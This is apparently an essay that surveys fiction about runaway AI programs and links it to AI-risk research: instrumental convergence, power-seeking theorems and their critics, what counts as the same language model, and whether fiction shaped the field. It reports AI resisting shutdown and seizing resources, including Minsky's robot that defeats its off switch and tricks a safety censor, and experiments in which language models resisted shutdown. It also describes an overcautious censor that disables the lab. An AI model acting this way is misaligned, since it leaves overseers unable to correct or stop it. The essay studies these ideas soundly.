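Domino meets only half the definition of a runaway program, because it has enormous influence that nobody granted but uses it as its maker, Michaelmas, wishes. Kirkus Reviews (1977) calls it "loyal". In the essay, Budrys describes the book as an old idea, the secret master of the world, made believable by an "auxiliary data-processor" that lets the master keep up with events. The ambition is Michaelmas's, and Domino should stop when he tells it to. Whether it harms anyone depends on his conscience. Only Michaelmas knows that Domino exists, so nobody else can bargain with it.

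Budrys had worked out this arrangement early. He typed the first 57 pages in a few days in January 1965, and was chagrined when Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, which has a computer with a personality, was published first.

Sleight (2008), in *Yesterday's Tomorrows*, points out that the reader has to accept, more or less as an axiom, that access to so much information doesn't corrupt Michaelmas. Antick Musings compares the peace Michaelmas creates to the case for the European Union, except that he does it by secret plot instead of publicly and democratically. Budrys, however, wrote that when he looked around in 1981, he wished Michaelmas really were in charge.

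Sleight also notices that Michaelmas hardly worries about companies but does worry about governments and the United Nations, which are almost invisible in *Neuromancer*. The difference affects who could misuse a program like Domino. Gibson's AIs belong to a family firm with lawyers and bank accounts, so the Turing Registry at least has somebody to watch. Domino obeys Michaelmas, which protects him but would not help anyone else if his judgement failed.

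### Software that evolved

In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and its sequels, humans live on about two hundred worlds. A society of AIs called the TechnoCore runs the devices they use to travel and communicate between worlds, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The AIs evolved in symbiosis with humans but have since decided that they no longer need them.

Simmons later traced the Core's ancestry to Tierra, a real simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Ray filled a block of computer memory with short programs that copied themselves, with occasional random errors. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and those that copied themselves best became common. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Before long, parasitic programs of about 45 instructions appeared without anyone having designed them. They could not copy themselves alone, so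 they used their neighbours' copying code.

Evolved software has no reason to stop when it has enough, because programs that stopped would have left fewer copies than those that carried on. It should cooperate with others only while it benefits from doing so. The Core's dealings with humans follow this pattern. Kirkus Reviews' 1997 review of *The Rise of Endymion* describes a deal in which the AIs supply the Church with parasites that give people immortality. In return, the Church declares holy war on the Ousters, a peaceful people whom the Core considers a threat.

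However, competition does not give a population of programs a single goal. The AIs in Simmons's Core are split into factions that disagree about whether to keep humans at all, so a deal with one faction may not bind the others. In *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), humans discover that the Core has been using the brains of people who pass through its travel portals as extra computing power. Their leader has the portals destroyed, which breaks up human civilization and ends the Core's hold on it. The Core survives and looks for new partners.

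Programs that evolve do not always try to rule. In Melissa Scott's *Night Sky Mine* (1996), programs have run wild after a great computer crash, and an interface shows them to people as plants and animals. Trained workers hunt and harvest them. A program can be very good at competing for memory without having any interest in governing.

### Minsky's three risks

Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition of *True Names*. Much of it is about the human mind. He thought the mind steers its own machinery through symbols it doesn't understand, as Vinge's warlocks steer the network. He also predicted that instead of writing programs step by step, people would tell a computer what they wanted, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code.

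Minsky warned that people often do not know what they want. He considered it self-deception to say, "I know what I want, but I can't express it clearly," because this assumes that a person has a single inner self with unmixed wishes. If someone's wishes conflict, a better way of communicating them to the machine will not help.

He also thought it dangerous to give servants, programmed or otherwise, a wide choice of methods, because each added method is another way for a goal to go wrong, as in the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice. Hogan's TITAN is an example. The surveyors asked for level ground, and the network, which was free to choose the method, used bombardment.

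Minsky's "ultimate risk" was a goal-seeking program designed to make itself steadily more powerful. He expected people to build one partly out of laziness, to avoid deciding what they want. He suggested that a person given three wishes might first ask the genie what to wish for. A slight accident of design could lead such powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours. In his examples from fiction, the robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" protect people from themselves, Colossus protects them from an enemy, and Arthur C. Clarke's HAL decides that its crew is not good enough for the mission. He wrote that the Mailman simply has "motives of its very own".

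If Erythrina is right, the Mailman in Vernor Vinge's "True Names" got its motive from the agency that designed it, much as the robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" got theirs from their designer.

In the afterword, Minsky presents each machine's takeover as a separate accident and does not explain why machines with such different goals all end up in charge. He also had a more general idea, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit to him in their AI textbook. He suggested that a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers, even though proving the hypothesis is not a hostile goal and has nothing to do with people.

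### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have the same reasons to survive and gain resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. This is close to the plot of *The Adolescence of P-1*, except that the program in the novel was told to collect storage.

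Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, published in 2012. He listed five things that would help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. As an argument about danger, it goes like this:

1. A program has a goal that depends on what happens in the world, and it chooses actions by how well they serve that goal.
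2. For most goals of this kind, the program will do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal and has more resources.
3. The program is capable enough to recognize this and to find ways of getting those things.
4. Some of those ways are at people's expense, because people control the off switch and own the resources.
5. The program does not care enough about people, or about obeying them, to give up the advantage.
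6. The program will therefore tend to resist control and take resources that nobody granted it.

Bostrom supported the fifth step with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, greater intelligence alone will not make a program kind.

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of the second step in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They modelled a program's surroundings as a set of situations linked by the actions available in each. A goal assigns a value to each situation, and an optimal policy is the rule for choosing actions that yields the most value over time.

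In a small example of the result, a program can either let somebody switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Only the final outcome counts. Four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The switched-off outcome gets the highest value in six of these arrangements, and staying on is the best choice in the other 18. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99 per cent of the arrangements.

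The paper defines a situation's power as the best result a perfect planner could get from there, averaged over many goals. If values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 0.5 and staying on has a power of 0.75. The program doesn't have to value survival to prefer staying on, because most of the things it might value require it to still be running.

### Objections and replies

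Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a neuroscientist and an AI researcher, argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans want to survive and rule because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and engineers need not build such drives into machines. Russell's standard reply is that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This answers the claim that only evolution can produce self-preservation, but it does not show that the robot's reason will be strong. A robot that also cares about obeying its owner may have a better reason to stop. Even if Zador and LeCun were right, their argument would not apply to the TechnoCore, which did evolve.

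A more technical complaint is that developers train a system towards particular behaviour rather than choosing its goals at random. The share of all possible goals that favour staying on may therefore be a poor guide to whether a trained system's goals do. In 2024, David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* raised five challenges to the leading theorems. The theorems also use a much weaker idea of power than most people have in mind, since they count keeping three outcomes available instead of one, which is far less than governing a country.

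Turner himself has criticised the 2021 paper because it describes perfect planners, which real training doesn't produce. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that changing a few settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár dealt with training more directly, considering only goals that would have produced good behaviour during training. They found that a system might still avoid shutdown in a new situation, because training had not determined what it valued there. But they assumed that the system learns a goal, and that it is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. The second assumption is hard to defend for a system whose developers have spent months pushing it towards one kind of behaviour.

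J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that rational agents, even with randomly chosen desires, lean towards keeping those desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He found no tendency towards the other items on the list, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

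Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler went further in 2025 and rejected goal preservation too. They argued that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. They are probably right that dropping a goal need not be irrational. But a program that judges every action by its present goal would still predict a worse result if engineers replaced that goal, so it would have a reason to stop them.

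Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, also from 2025, takes a position between the two sides. He finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it often predicts little, because without knowing a program's goal, we may not be able to tell which of two options, such as a bank or a laboratory, gives it more power. The thesis is more useful when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. This seems the most reasonable view so far. It also implies that the thesis predicts least about the modest systems that are easiest to test, although some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments.

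### Which plots need the argument?

In several of the stories, the program causes trouble without seeking power. Joe answers every question because it wants to do its job better, and it gains nothing if an answer leads to a poisoning. TITAN levels the site with a machine it already controls and doesn't want to control anything else. Both programs have badly specified tasks, and a better description of what people would not accept might have prevented the trouble.

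P-1 spreads because Gregory told it to, so the argument isn't needed to explain its growth either. The argument is needed to explain its later plans, because nobody told it to found a company or become a security monitor. It does these things because they help it get storage and stay safe. Spartacus has its survival instinct from the beginning. The argument isn't needed for the evolved programs, since competition removes those that fail to gather resources, whether or not any of them can plan.

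Wintermute needs money, a team and control of Freeside's machinery only because they bring it closer to merging with Neuromancer, and it gives up its separate existence to do so. An agent whose goal can be completed has a reason to survive until then, but not necessarily afterwards.

The Mailman's behavior is the hardest to explain unless power is a means to another goal. Its assignment was to protect computers, which does not obviously require control of Venezuela, large parts of Alaska or a group of frightened hackers. Controlling them makes sense only because it helps a program that expects people to interfere. The assignment was also badly specified, since it made no exception for the program's owners. With that exception, the Mailman might still have sought control of Venezuela, but its owners could have ordered it to give the country back.

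## Who is the program once it can copy itself, merge or pose as a person?

The Mailman's owners would have had to find it before they could give it that order, and nearly everyone in *True Names* looks for it in the wrong way. The government and the hackers both try to learn who it is, which works on people because each has one body and one legal name, but the Mailman has neither.

### What a true name is good for

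Vinge opens the novella with the old belief that anyone who learned a sorcerer's true name could destroy or enslave him with ordinary spells. A hacker's true name is the legal name behind the online disguise. An enemy who learns it can trace the hacker's address, power supply, computer licence and body, and attack any of them. Virginia's agents know Pollack's name, so they can monitor his home processor and follow him across the Other Plane even when he is disguised as a dog.

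Hackers try to find each other's real names by writing huge programs that search government personnel records for quirks they have noticed in one another. Pollack once spent months on a scheme to search secret photo files for the Slimey Limey's face, which he thought looked too ordinary to be invented, but he found nothing.

These methods work only if there is a person to find. The Mailman can use them against people, and it warns Pollack that it has almost worked out his name and Erythrina's, but Pollack and Erythrina cannot use them against the Mailman. Ten weeks after the battle, Pollack complains that nobody found its True Name, although he and Erythrina have erased it by then. To erase it, they needed to know which computers it was running on and where its spare copies were, and they could not have learned either from a name.

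Masks can also mislead people about who is left. When Pollack returns to the Coven's castle after the battle, most of the crowd there are simulators that the Limey uses to make the place seem strong. Virginia watches through a frog on Pollack's shoulder. The Limey asks Pollack whether it is really him, and later names Erythrina as the likely source of the new presence on the network. Pollack alters the frog's transmission so that Virginia hears "Robin Hood", the name of another hacker. The government already has Erythrina's legal name and address, but the false name keeps it from learning that she is a suspect.

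### Erythrina's copy

Pollack can take a pistol to Providence because he knows Erythrina's name and address. But by the time he gets there, killing her might not be enough, because she has started to copy herself.

Debby Charteris, the woman behind Erythrina, has had a stroke and often loses her train of thought. On the Other Plane, a program backs up the last thirty seconds of her short-term memory and reloads it when her attention fails. It can also fill in for her for several seconds. Each time she connects, she transfers a little more of herself to a second program, the kernel she adapted from the Mailman. She says it is growing into an Erythrina who is "also truly me". She compares this to Bertrand Russell's hope, in old age, of spreading his interests so widely that he would scarcely notice his body's death, though she says that for Russell it was wishful thinking.

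In his afterword, Marvin Minsky questions whether Debby Charteris is right. He asks whether simulated people would be genuine extensions of the originals, or new "person-things" that resemble them only through some structural coincidence. He does not answer directly, but says we would first have to know what our own selves are, and argues that we understand very little about them. He then turns to how much a simulated life could be like an ordinary one, and answers that it could be very much the same. He may be right, but a copy could have a rich life and still not be her.

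The roboticist Hans Moravec had no such doubts. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), he imagines a robot surgeon who copies about a hundred brain cells at a time into a computer. The patient is awake and holds a button that switches between the cells and their simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the cells and moves on to the next group, until the whole mind runs on the computer.

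Moravec calls the method in *True Names* "particularly slow and gentle". He describes Erythrina as having advanced senility and replacing each ability as she loses it. His description fits the memory program better than the kernel, which grows alongside a woman who is still lucid. The difference matters because gradual replacement ends with one person and copying with two.

The ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus covers both cases. If sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, is it still the same ship? And if somebody builds a second ship from the old planks, which of the two is the original? In *Digital Theseus*, Apostu (2025) applies the puzzle to *Neuromancer* and argues that identity was never fixed, so the repaired ship is still Theseus's. This is a reasonable answer to the first question, but it doesn't settle which of two ships is the original, which a harbourmaster would need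 to know to collect an unpaid bill.

Moravec thinks a person is a pattern and a process that can exist in more than one copy, just as the same message can appear in every copy of a book. In his view, a faithful copy is as good as the original, and nobody is dead until the last copy is gone. But copies that run separately have different experiences and become different people. He therefore thinks that destroying one of two copies straight away does no harm, but destroying one after a year is murder.

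By this standard, Erythrina's copy has hardly begun to become a different person. She says it is as slow as the Mailman, which needed about 25 minutes for each second of thought. Even if the copy had been running since the battle, ten weeks would have given it only about an hour of experience. Debby has lived through all ten weeks, but she transfers more of herself to the copy whenever she connects. The two will diverge faster after Debby dies, or once she designs the faster processors she has in mind.

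Moravec's view also suggests that every copy made after a crime would be guilty, because each one continues the person who committed it. A copy made the day before would be innocent, even though it might well have done the same thing. A program could therefore avoid blame by erasing itself and restarting from an old backup. Courts would probably reject this, with some justification, because the backup has the same character and may be just as dangerous.

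Copying also makes it unclear when a program is off. Pollack and Erythrina stop the simulator DON.MAC by leaving its spare copies no computers to run on. Pollack later finds one more copy of its program, which cannot run. An engineer would consider DON off, but by Moravec's standard it might not be dead, since somebody could perhaps repair the copy.

### Two minds become one

Merging raises the opposite problem, because no mind that remains afterwards is clearly either of the originals. In *Neuromancer*, Wintermute wants to merge but cannot say why. *Something Bigger*, an essay on the novel's two AIs, quotes Wintermute comparing its drive to a salmon's urge to swim upstream. Wintermute expects to "cease" when it merges, and can only speculate about what it will be part of.

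Neuromancer, the other AI, has more to lose than Wintermute, which has to borrow faces from people's memories. Neuromancer makes its own personality. It also stores the dead in a form that lets them think and feel that they are alive. It tells the hacker Case that it too will soon die.

*Something Bigger* suggests that the AIs' designer, Marie-France Tessier, split one mind into two AIs to get it past the law. Wintermute is driven to become something greater but does not understand what it is seeking, while Neuromancer understands itself but has no wish to grow. An inspector who examined them separately might not find an AI trying to make itself smarter. The novel never gives this as her reason, but the reading shows a gap in any law that has inspectors check programs one at a time.

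Wintermute made several promises but no longer exists, and the merged AI has made none of its own. Case does get his money. The Dixie Flatline, the recorded mind of Case's dead colleague, asks Case to erase it when the job is over, but on the last page Case hears what sounds like its laugh, which suggests it was not erased. He has also just seen Neuromancer, his dead girlfriend and himself in cyberspace. Apparently the AI has kept a copy of him too, and nothing in the book suggests he agreed to it.

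According to *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), the merged mind broke apart after it met its counterpart from Alpha Centauri, and the pieces took on the forms of Voodoo spirits. Reiss-Davis notes that in the two sequels people treat the AIs as gods and build a Voodoo religion around them. Anyone who had made a bargain with the merged AI would then have had to work out which piece, if any, was bound by it.

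In Masamune Shirow's manga *The Ghost in the Shell* and Mamoru Oshii's 1995 film of it, a program claims legal protection and merges with another mind. In the film, police hunt a hacker they call the Puppet Master, who breaks into people's computerized brains and gives them false memories. They assume the hacker is human, but it is Project 2501, a program that Japan's foreign ministry built for espionage and that became self-aware as it moved through the network. Its makers treat its self-awareness as a fault and try to confine it to a body.

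The program escapes in a newly built artificial body and ends up at Section 9, the security unit where Major Motoko Kusanagi works. There it says that it is a living being and asks for political asylum. An official objects that it is only a program designed to preserve itself. The program replies that DNA could be described the same way.

This is a good reply to the official, because self-preservation doesn't rule out being alive. But it doesn't prove that the Puppet Master is alive, since a computer virus also preserves itself and has no claim to asylum. Better evidence is that the program can discuss its situation, make a request and give reasons for it.

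The foreign ministry's agents steal the body before anyone rules on the request. Kusanagi chases them and connects her mind to the program's. It asks her to merge with it, saying that it cannot yet have offspring or die, as living things do. She points out that it can copy itself. It answers that copies are identical, so one virus could destroy them all, and that life survives through variety.

Simple arithmetic supports the argument about viruses. Suppose an attack has a one in ten chance of destroying a program. Ten identical copies would all have the same weakness, so the attack would destroy all of them one time in ten. Ten programs with unrelated weaknesses would all be lost only once in ten billion times. But the Puppet Master could get this variety without Kusanagi by making small random changes to its copies and keeping those that still worked, which is roughly how Thomas Ray's simulated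 programs evolved in Tierra. A merger would add a human mind with its own history, which random changes are unlikely to produce.

Kusanagi asks for a guarantee that she will still be herself. The program says it can't give one, and that her wish to stay the same limits her. They merge just before snipers destroy the program's body and most of hers. Her colleague Batou saves her brain and puts it in the artificial body of a child. When she wakes, she tells him she is now neither the Major nor the Puppet Master.

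If she is right, neither the asylum applicant nor the police's suspect exists any more. It would be odd if a program could clear its criminal record by merging. When two companies merge, the new company normally takes over the debts of both. The law could treat merged minds the same way, whatever they say about their identity, but it would first have to accept that programs can owe debts.

### Valentina becomes a company

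Joseph H. Delaney, a lawyer, and Marc Stiegler take up this legal problem in *Valentina: Soul in Sapphire* (1984). Part of the novel first appeared as a novella in *Analog* and, according to Worlds Without End, earned a Hugo nomination. A gifted programmer, Celeste Hackett, accidentally brings the program Valentina to life on Valentine's Day. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Delaney, Joseph H*, Valentina looks for memory space in mainframes around the world and tries to prove her selfhood. In the publisher's description on Goodreads' *Valentina*, she is also enslaved, escapes, comes under attack and is nearly purged.

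She forms a corporation to protect herself. A company can own property, sign contracts and go to court, and it is already an artificial person in law. According to *All Volitional Beings Deserve Rights* (2013), she first gains a company's rights and then uses them to win her own freedom. Filing incorporation forms electronically was still science fiction in 1984. The essay notes that it is now routine, and that a government office cannot know who or what filled in the forms.

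Incorporation gives Valentina a legal name, which the Mailman never had, along with an address for official letters and property that a court can seize. She gains protection but becomes easier to control, a trade that may benefit both sides. However, the protection applies to the company. If the company owns her code, anyone who erases her has destroyed company property, a much less serious offence than murder. A Goodreads reviewer notes that the novel itself shows how imperfect such protection is.

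The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has since argued that a program could get something similar under existing US law. A person would set up a limited liability company, write its rules so that a program makes the decisions, and then leave the company. The program could then act through the company without anyone having to decide whether the program has a mind.

Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, considers what a court should do if a computer system asks to be treated as a person and not as property. He would grant the request if the system had three capacities: to interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication, to have a sense of itself and care about its plan for its life, and to live with other persons on terms of at least mutual self-interest.

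Valentina would probably pass. The Mailman fails the last condition because it kills the people it works with. Wintermute is harder to classify because it has a plan and cares about it, but the plan is to stop being a separate self, and it has very little sense of what that self is.

Hubbard's conditions describe one applicant at a time. The Kurzweil Library's *A Jurisprudence of Artilects*, an essay on legal standing for artificial minds, recognizes that such a mind could be copied without limit. It assumes that each mind's code and data will be controlled together from a central location. This would make it possible to say where one legal person ends and another begins, but Valentina would not fit the assumption if parts of her were spread over the world's mainframes with no central control.

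Corporate law is more flexible here. A company with fifty branches is one legal person, liable for what any of them does. If Valentina's copies all acted for one company, an injured person could sue that company without proving which copy was at fault. An engineer would still need to work out which copies to switch off, and a copy could always leave and form its own company.

The novel also questions whether humans meet the standard that people apply to programs. In a passage quoted in a Goodreads review, Valentina examines a human mind and is horrified to find that it stores new memories by overwriting old ones, whereas she only adds to hers. She first concludes that people can have no identity at all. Then she notices that recent and useful memories survive while others gradually fade, and decides that a person can have an identity that changes. Valentina would still contain a complete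 version of herself from last year, unlike Debby Charteris or any other human.

### What counts as the same language model?

The Dixie Flatline is the closest of these characters to a language model. The recording of his mind is fixed. When Case disconnects and reconnects it, it doesn't remember that they were just talking. Case then attaches a separate memory store so it can keep track of the job.

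A language model has a similar arrangement. Its weights, the file of learned numbers, normally stay the same while people use it. One conversation differs from another mainly in the text so far. The persona is separate from both, because a company can train new weights to answer in the same character and under the same name.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asked which of these a user is talking to. He argued against the weights, because the same weights take part in many conversations at once and can express conflicting views. He also argued against the machine, because one machine serves many users and a conversation can move between machines. He preferred something tied to a single conversation, which he called a thread.

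Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, was more sceptical in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025). He warned of a "persisting interlocutor illusion". A user seems to be talking to one companion throughout, but different data centres may process successive replies, connected only by the record of the conversation.

Moravec had already considered a mind whose program moves from processor to processor while it thinks. He saw no problem with this, because the pattern continues. In his example the mind's whole state moves, whereas a language model may have to rebuild its state by rereading the conversation. But the same weights processing the same text should produce essentially the same state, so very little is lost. This supports Chalmers's account of what makes a conversation continuous, but it does not answer Birch's larger worry that users may take this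 continuity for a conscious companion.

Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* (2025) focuses more on how AI systems will behave. Its title refers to Pando, an aspen grove in Utah that looks like thousands of trees but has one root system. Kulveit argued that ideas of individuality based on humans and other animals fit AI systems badly, and that it is unclear what the "self" is when people discuss a model's self-interest.

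What a model identifies with would affect what it has reason to do if it wants to survive. A system that identified with its weights would have a reason to copy them to another computer. One that identified with a single conversation would gain little from this unless the conversation's text was copied too. One that identified with its persona might accept deletion if its successor had the same character. It isn't safe to assume that a model has a settled view on this, especially as some experiments have found that changing a persona's name can change its behaviour.

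"Switching it off" also has several meanings here. A user can end a single thread by closing a conversation for good, which happens millions of times a day. A company can stop offering a model but keep its weights, as Anthropic promised in November 2025 to do with its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Only deleting every copy of the weights would make it impossible to run the model again.

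It is hard to assign responsibility to the thread or the weights alone. If an agent breaks into a bank's computers, the record of that conversation will show what it did and who instructed it. But ending the conversation doesn't change the weights, and another agent running on them may do the same thing for the next person who asks.

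## Did these stories shape the study of AI risk?

Chalmers and Kulveit were writing about real language models, but novelists had raised several of their questions forty years earlier. People who study AI may have got some of their worries from science fiction. A few have recorded what they read and what they took from it, and the best documented case begins with Vernor Vinge, who wrote *True Names*.

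### Vinge's wall

Vinge (1993) presented the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March of that year. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity" because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point.

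Vinge argued that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than its designers could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He took this argument from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

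Vinge did not expect laws to prevent this. He knew novelists had imagined bans on thinking machines, and cited Frank Herbert's *Dune*. But he argued that automation gives such an advantage in business and war that a country with a ban would only let another country build them first. He expected built-in rules of conduct to fail for a similar reason. A machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less capable than one without them, and competitors would choose the more capable machine.

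Nine of the essay's thirty numbered sources are works of fiction, including two by Vinge himself. Yet he cites *True Names* only once, for its slow-thinking mind, and doesn't use the Mailman's takeover of the government in his argument.

Fiction also influenced Vinge's essay through a difficulty that science fiction writers faced, rather than through a plot. Some of these writers try to work out in detail what technology may do, and Vinge wrote that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place godlike minds millions of years away, but their extrapolations now put such minds within decades, and they could not write convincingly about what came afterwards.

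Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* is too generous in crediting Vinge's essays of 1983 and 1993 with basically all the concepts that people in AI still argue about. The intelligence explosion was I. J. Good's idea, as Vinge acknowledged, and the 1993 essay doesn't argue that machines with very different goals would all seek power. It argues mostly from competition and from comparisons with how humans treat animals.

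In the 1965 paper, Good remarked that people seldom raised the problem of controlling such a machine outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." (Vinge's quotation from the paper leaves this out.) In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control eventually, and referred to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country whose people destroyed their machines for fear of being replaced by them. Fiction was therefore part of the discussion early on, but Turing and Good were writing before any of the novels in this history appeared.

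*True Names* had its clearest influence outside the study of AI. Abbate quotes the virtual reality pioneer Mark Pesce, who counted himself among those who had devoted their careers to realizing Vinge's vision. *Habitat*, an online game Lucasfilm created in 1985, had Vinge's face on its money. Tim May, a former Intel physicist, used the phrase "True Name" in a 1988 manifesto for anonymous, encrypted communication. These readers wanted to build something like the Other Plane, or to keep governments from watching it. Marvin Minsky was more interested in the AI. He gave a speech about the novella at a science fiction awards banquet before he wrote his afterword to it.

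### What Yudkowsky took from Vinge

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did much to make AI risk a subject of research. Yudkowsky (1998) recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to a mailing list, that he had borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47 he read Vinge's prediction that history would reach "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

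So Vinge did influence Yudkowsky, but the sentence comes from Vinge's commentary on his stories, not from a story. It also didn't frighten Yudkowsky, who was sure that superhuman minds, which he called Powers, would be ethical, and that he would survive and become one. By September 1998 he still expected them to be ethical, but he was no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms.

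Yudkowsky's sense that humanity might die out came from a debate about nanotechnology rather than from science fiction, according to his *Raised in Technophilia* (2008). In 1997 or 1998 he was arguing with other enthusiasts about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things atom by atom. Some of them thought it would be easy to defend against its misuse, with unassailable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that attack had been easier than defence since 1945. By the end of the debate he had noticed, for the first time, that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at risk. He concluded that people should build AI as fast as possible, which he already wanted, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

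Yudkowsky also does not blame science fiction for his early optimism. He had read many warnings that one careless mistake in space can kill, but they made little impression on him because the main character usually survived.

Both accounts are his own, and he wrote the second about ten years after the debate, but they are consistent. Vinge's book made him enthusiastic about superhuman AI, and an argument about weapons later made him notice the danger of extinction. If he had learned to fear AI from the Mailman, he would probably have been worried from the start.

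Other readers of Vinge were harder to convince. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity on the Extropians mailing list, and Vinge and Yudkowsky took part. Hal Finney began by asking whether humans could understand posthumans, a question people could debate without having read *True Names*.

### A researcher writes a novel

Ideas also moved from research into fiction. Minsky wrote *The Turing Option* (1992) with the science fiction writer Harry Harrison, who had suggested that a novel could bring the ideas in Minsky's *The Society of Mind* to more people. They planned for Harrison to draft the action and Minsky to supply the technical material (Minsky 1992). The hero, Brian Delaney, is a brilliant programmer with a severe brain injury, and repairing his brain gave Minsky a way to explain how he thought minds work.

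The chapters closest to later work on AI risk were left out of the novel because Harrison and the publisher's editor thought they would slow the story down. Minsky eventually agreed. In them, Brian's robot, Robin, starts a game of chess but keeps getting stuck on other calculations. A supervising program detects that the game has stopped and gives Robin a new top-level goal of letting nothing interfere with playing chess. When Brian reaches for the off switch, Robin pushes him away and cuts his arm. Brian's second attempt succeeds only because Robin is so busy creating self-defence programs that it can hardly move.

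Brian then installs a censor to block any action that might injure someone. When Robin tries to connect the off switch to a high-voltage line, the censor stops it. Robin then welds a metal plate over the switch so that the censor no longer recognizes it as dangerous, and wires it up. Brian makes the censor smarter, and it starts to look for hazards everywhere. It orders Robin to blunt the tools, cut up the electrical cables and weld the heavy objects in the laboratory together so that nobody can use them as clubs. Finally, Robin erases all its files because it cannot prove that they would never cause anyone pain.

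In a later version, Robin refuses to learn anything new because it fears that learning might change its goals and make everything it now considers good seem bad. Bostrom later included goal preservation in his list of things that help with almost any goal.

Omohundro made the same point about off switches in 2008, using a chess-playing robot, sixteen years after Minsky. There is no evidence that he had seen the deleted chapters, and each man could have reached the idea through his own research. Minsky was using a story to explain problems he already knew about, so this is a poor example of a scientist taking an idea from a novelist.

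### What researchers read

For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a role in how researchers chose careers and research topics, formed research communities, communicated with the public, and thought about ethics and future societies.

*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives mostly modest examples of fiction's influence on researchers. A researcher in network technology said that *Neuromancer* made his team think about a cooler interface but did not give them their research ideas. Another wanted to work on robots because of Isaac Asimov's stories. A major British AI centre has communal areas named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them.

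Other kinds of literature have influenced researchers too. One researcher who works on computers and emotion said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of people. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, to show how reading literature influenced him.

Dillon says that claims of direct influence are very rare, and that many turn out to be apocryphal or less clear than they seemed. But twenty interviews can show that an influence exists, not how common it is. If an influence affected one researcher in ten, a random sample of twenty would still miss it about 12 per cent of the time. The study also covered AI researchers in general, so it is weak evidence about the much smaller group who study AI risk.

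Interviews also depend on people knowing what influenced them. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) compares stories written by AI with stories about artificial humans written by 250 people in the United States, who were asked what had influenced them. One participant said they had read all the classic science fiction authors and were "probably" influenced by several, but could not think of any in particular.

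Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal studied the works instead of their readers. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, published in 2019, they surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four pairs:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
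| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Cave and Dihal link each hope to its fear through control. The last pair, dominance and uprising, fits these stories especially well. Michaelmas is dominant because Domino obeys him, and the National Security Agency's guard program becomes the Mailman because nobody can control it. Erythrina fits the first pair, immortality and inhumanity, because she hopes to live on as a program but may leave behind only a copy.

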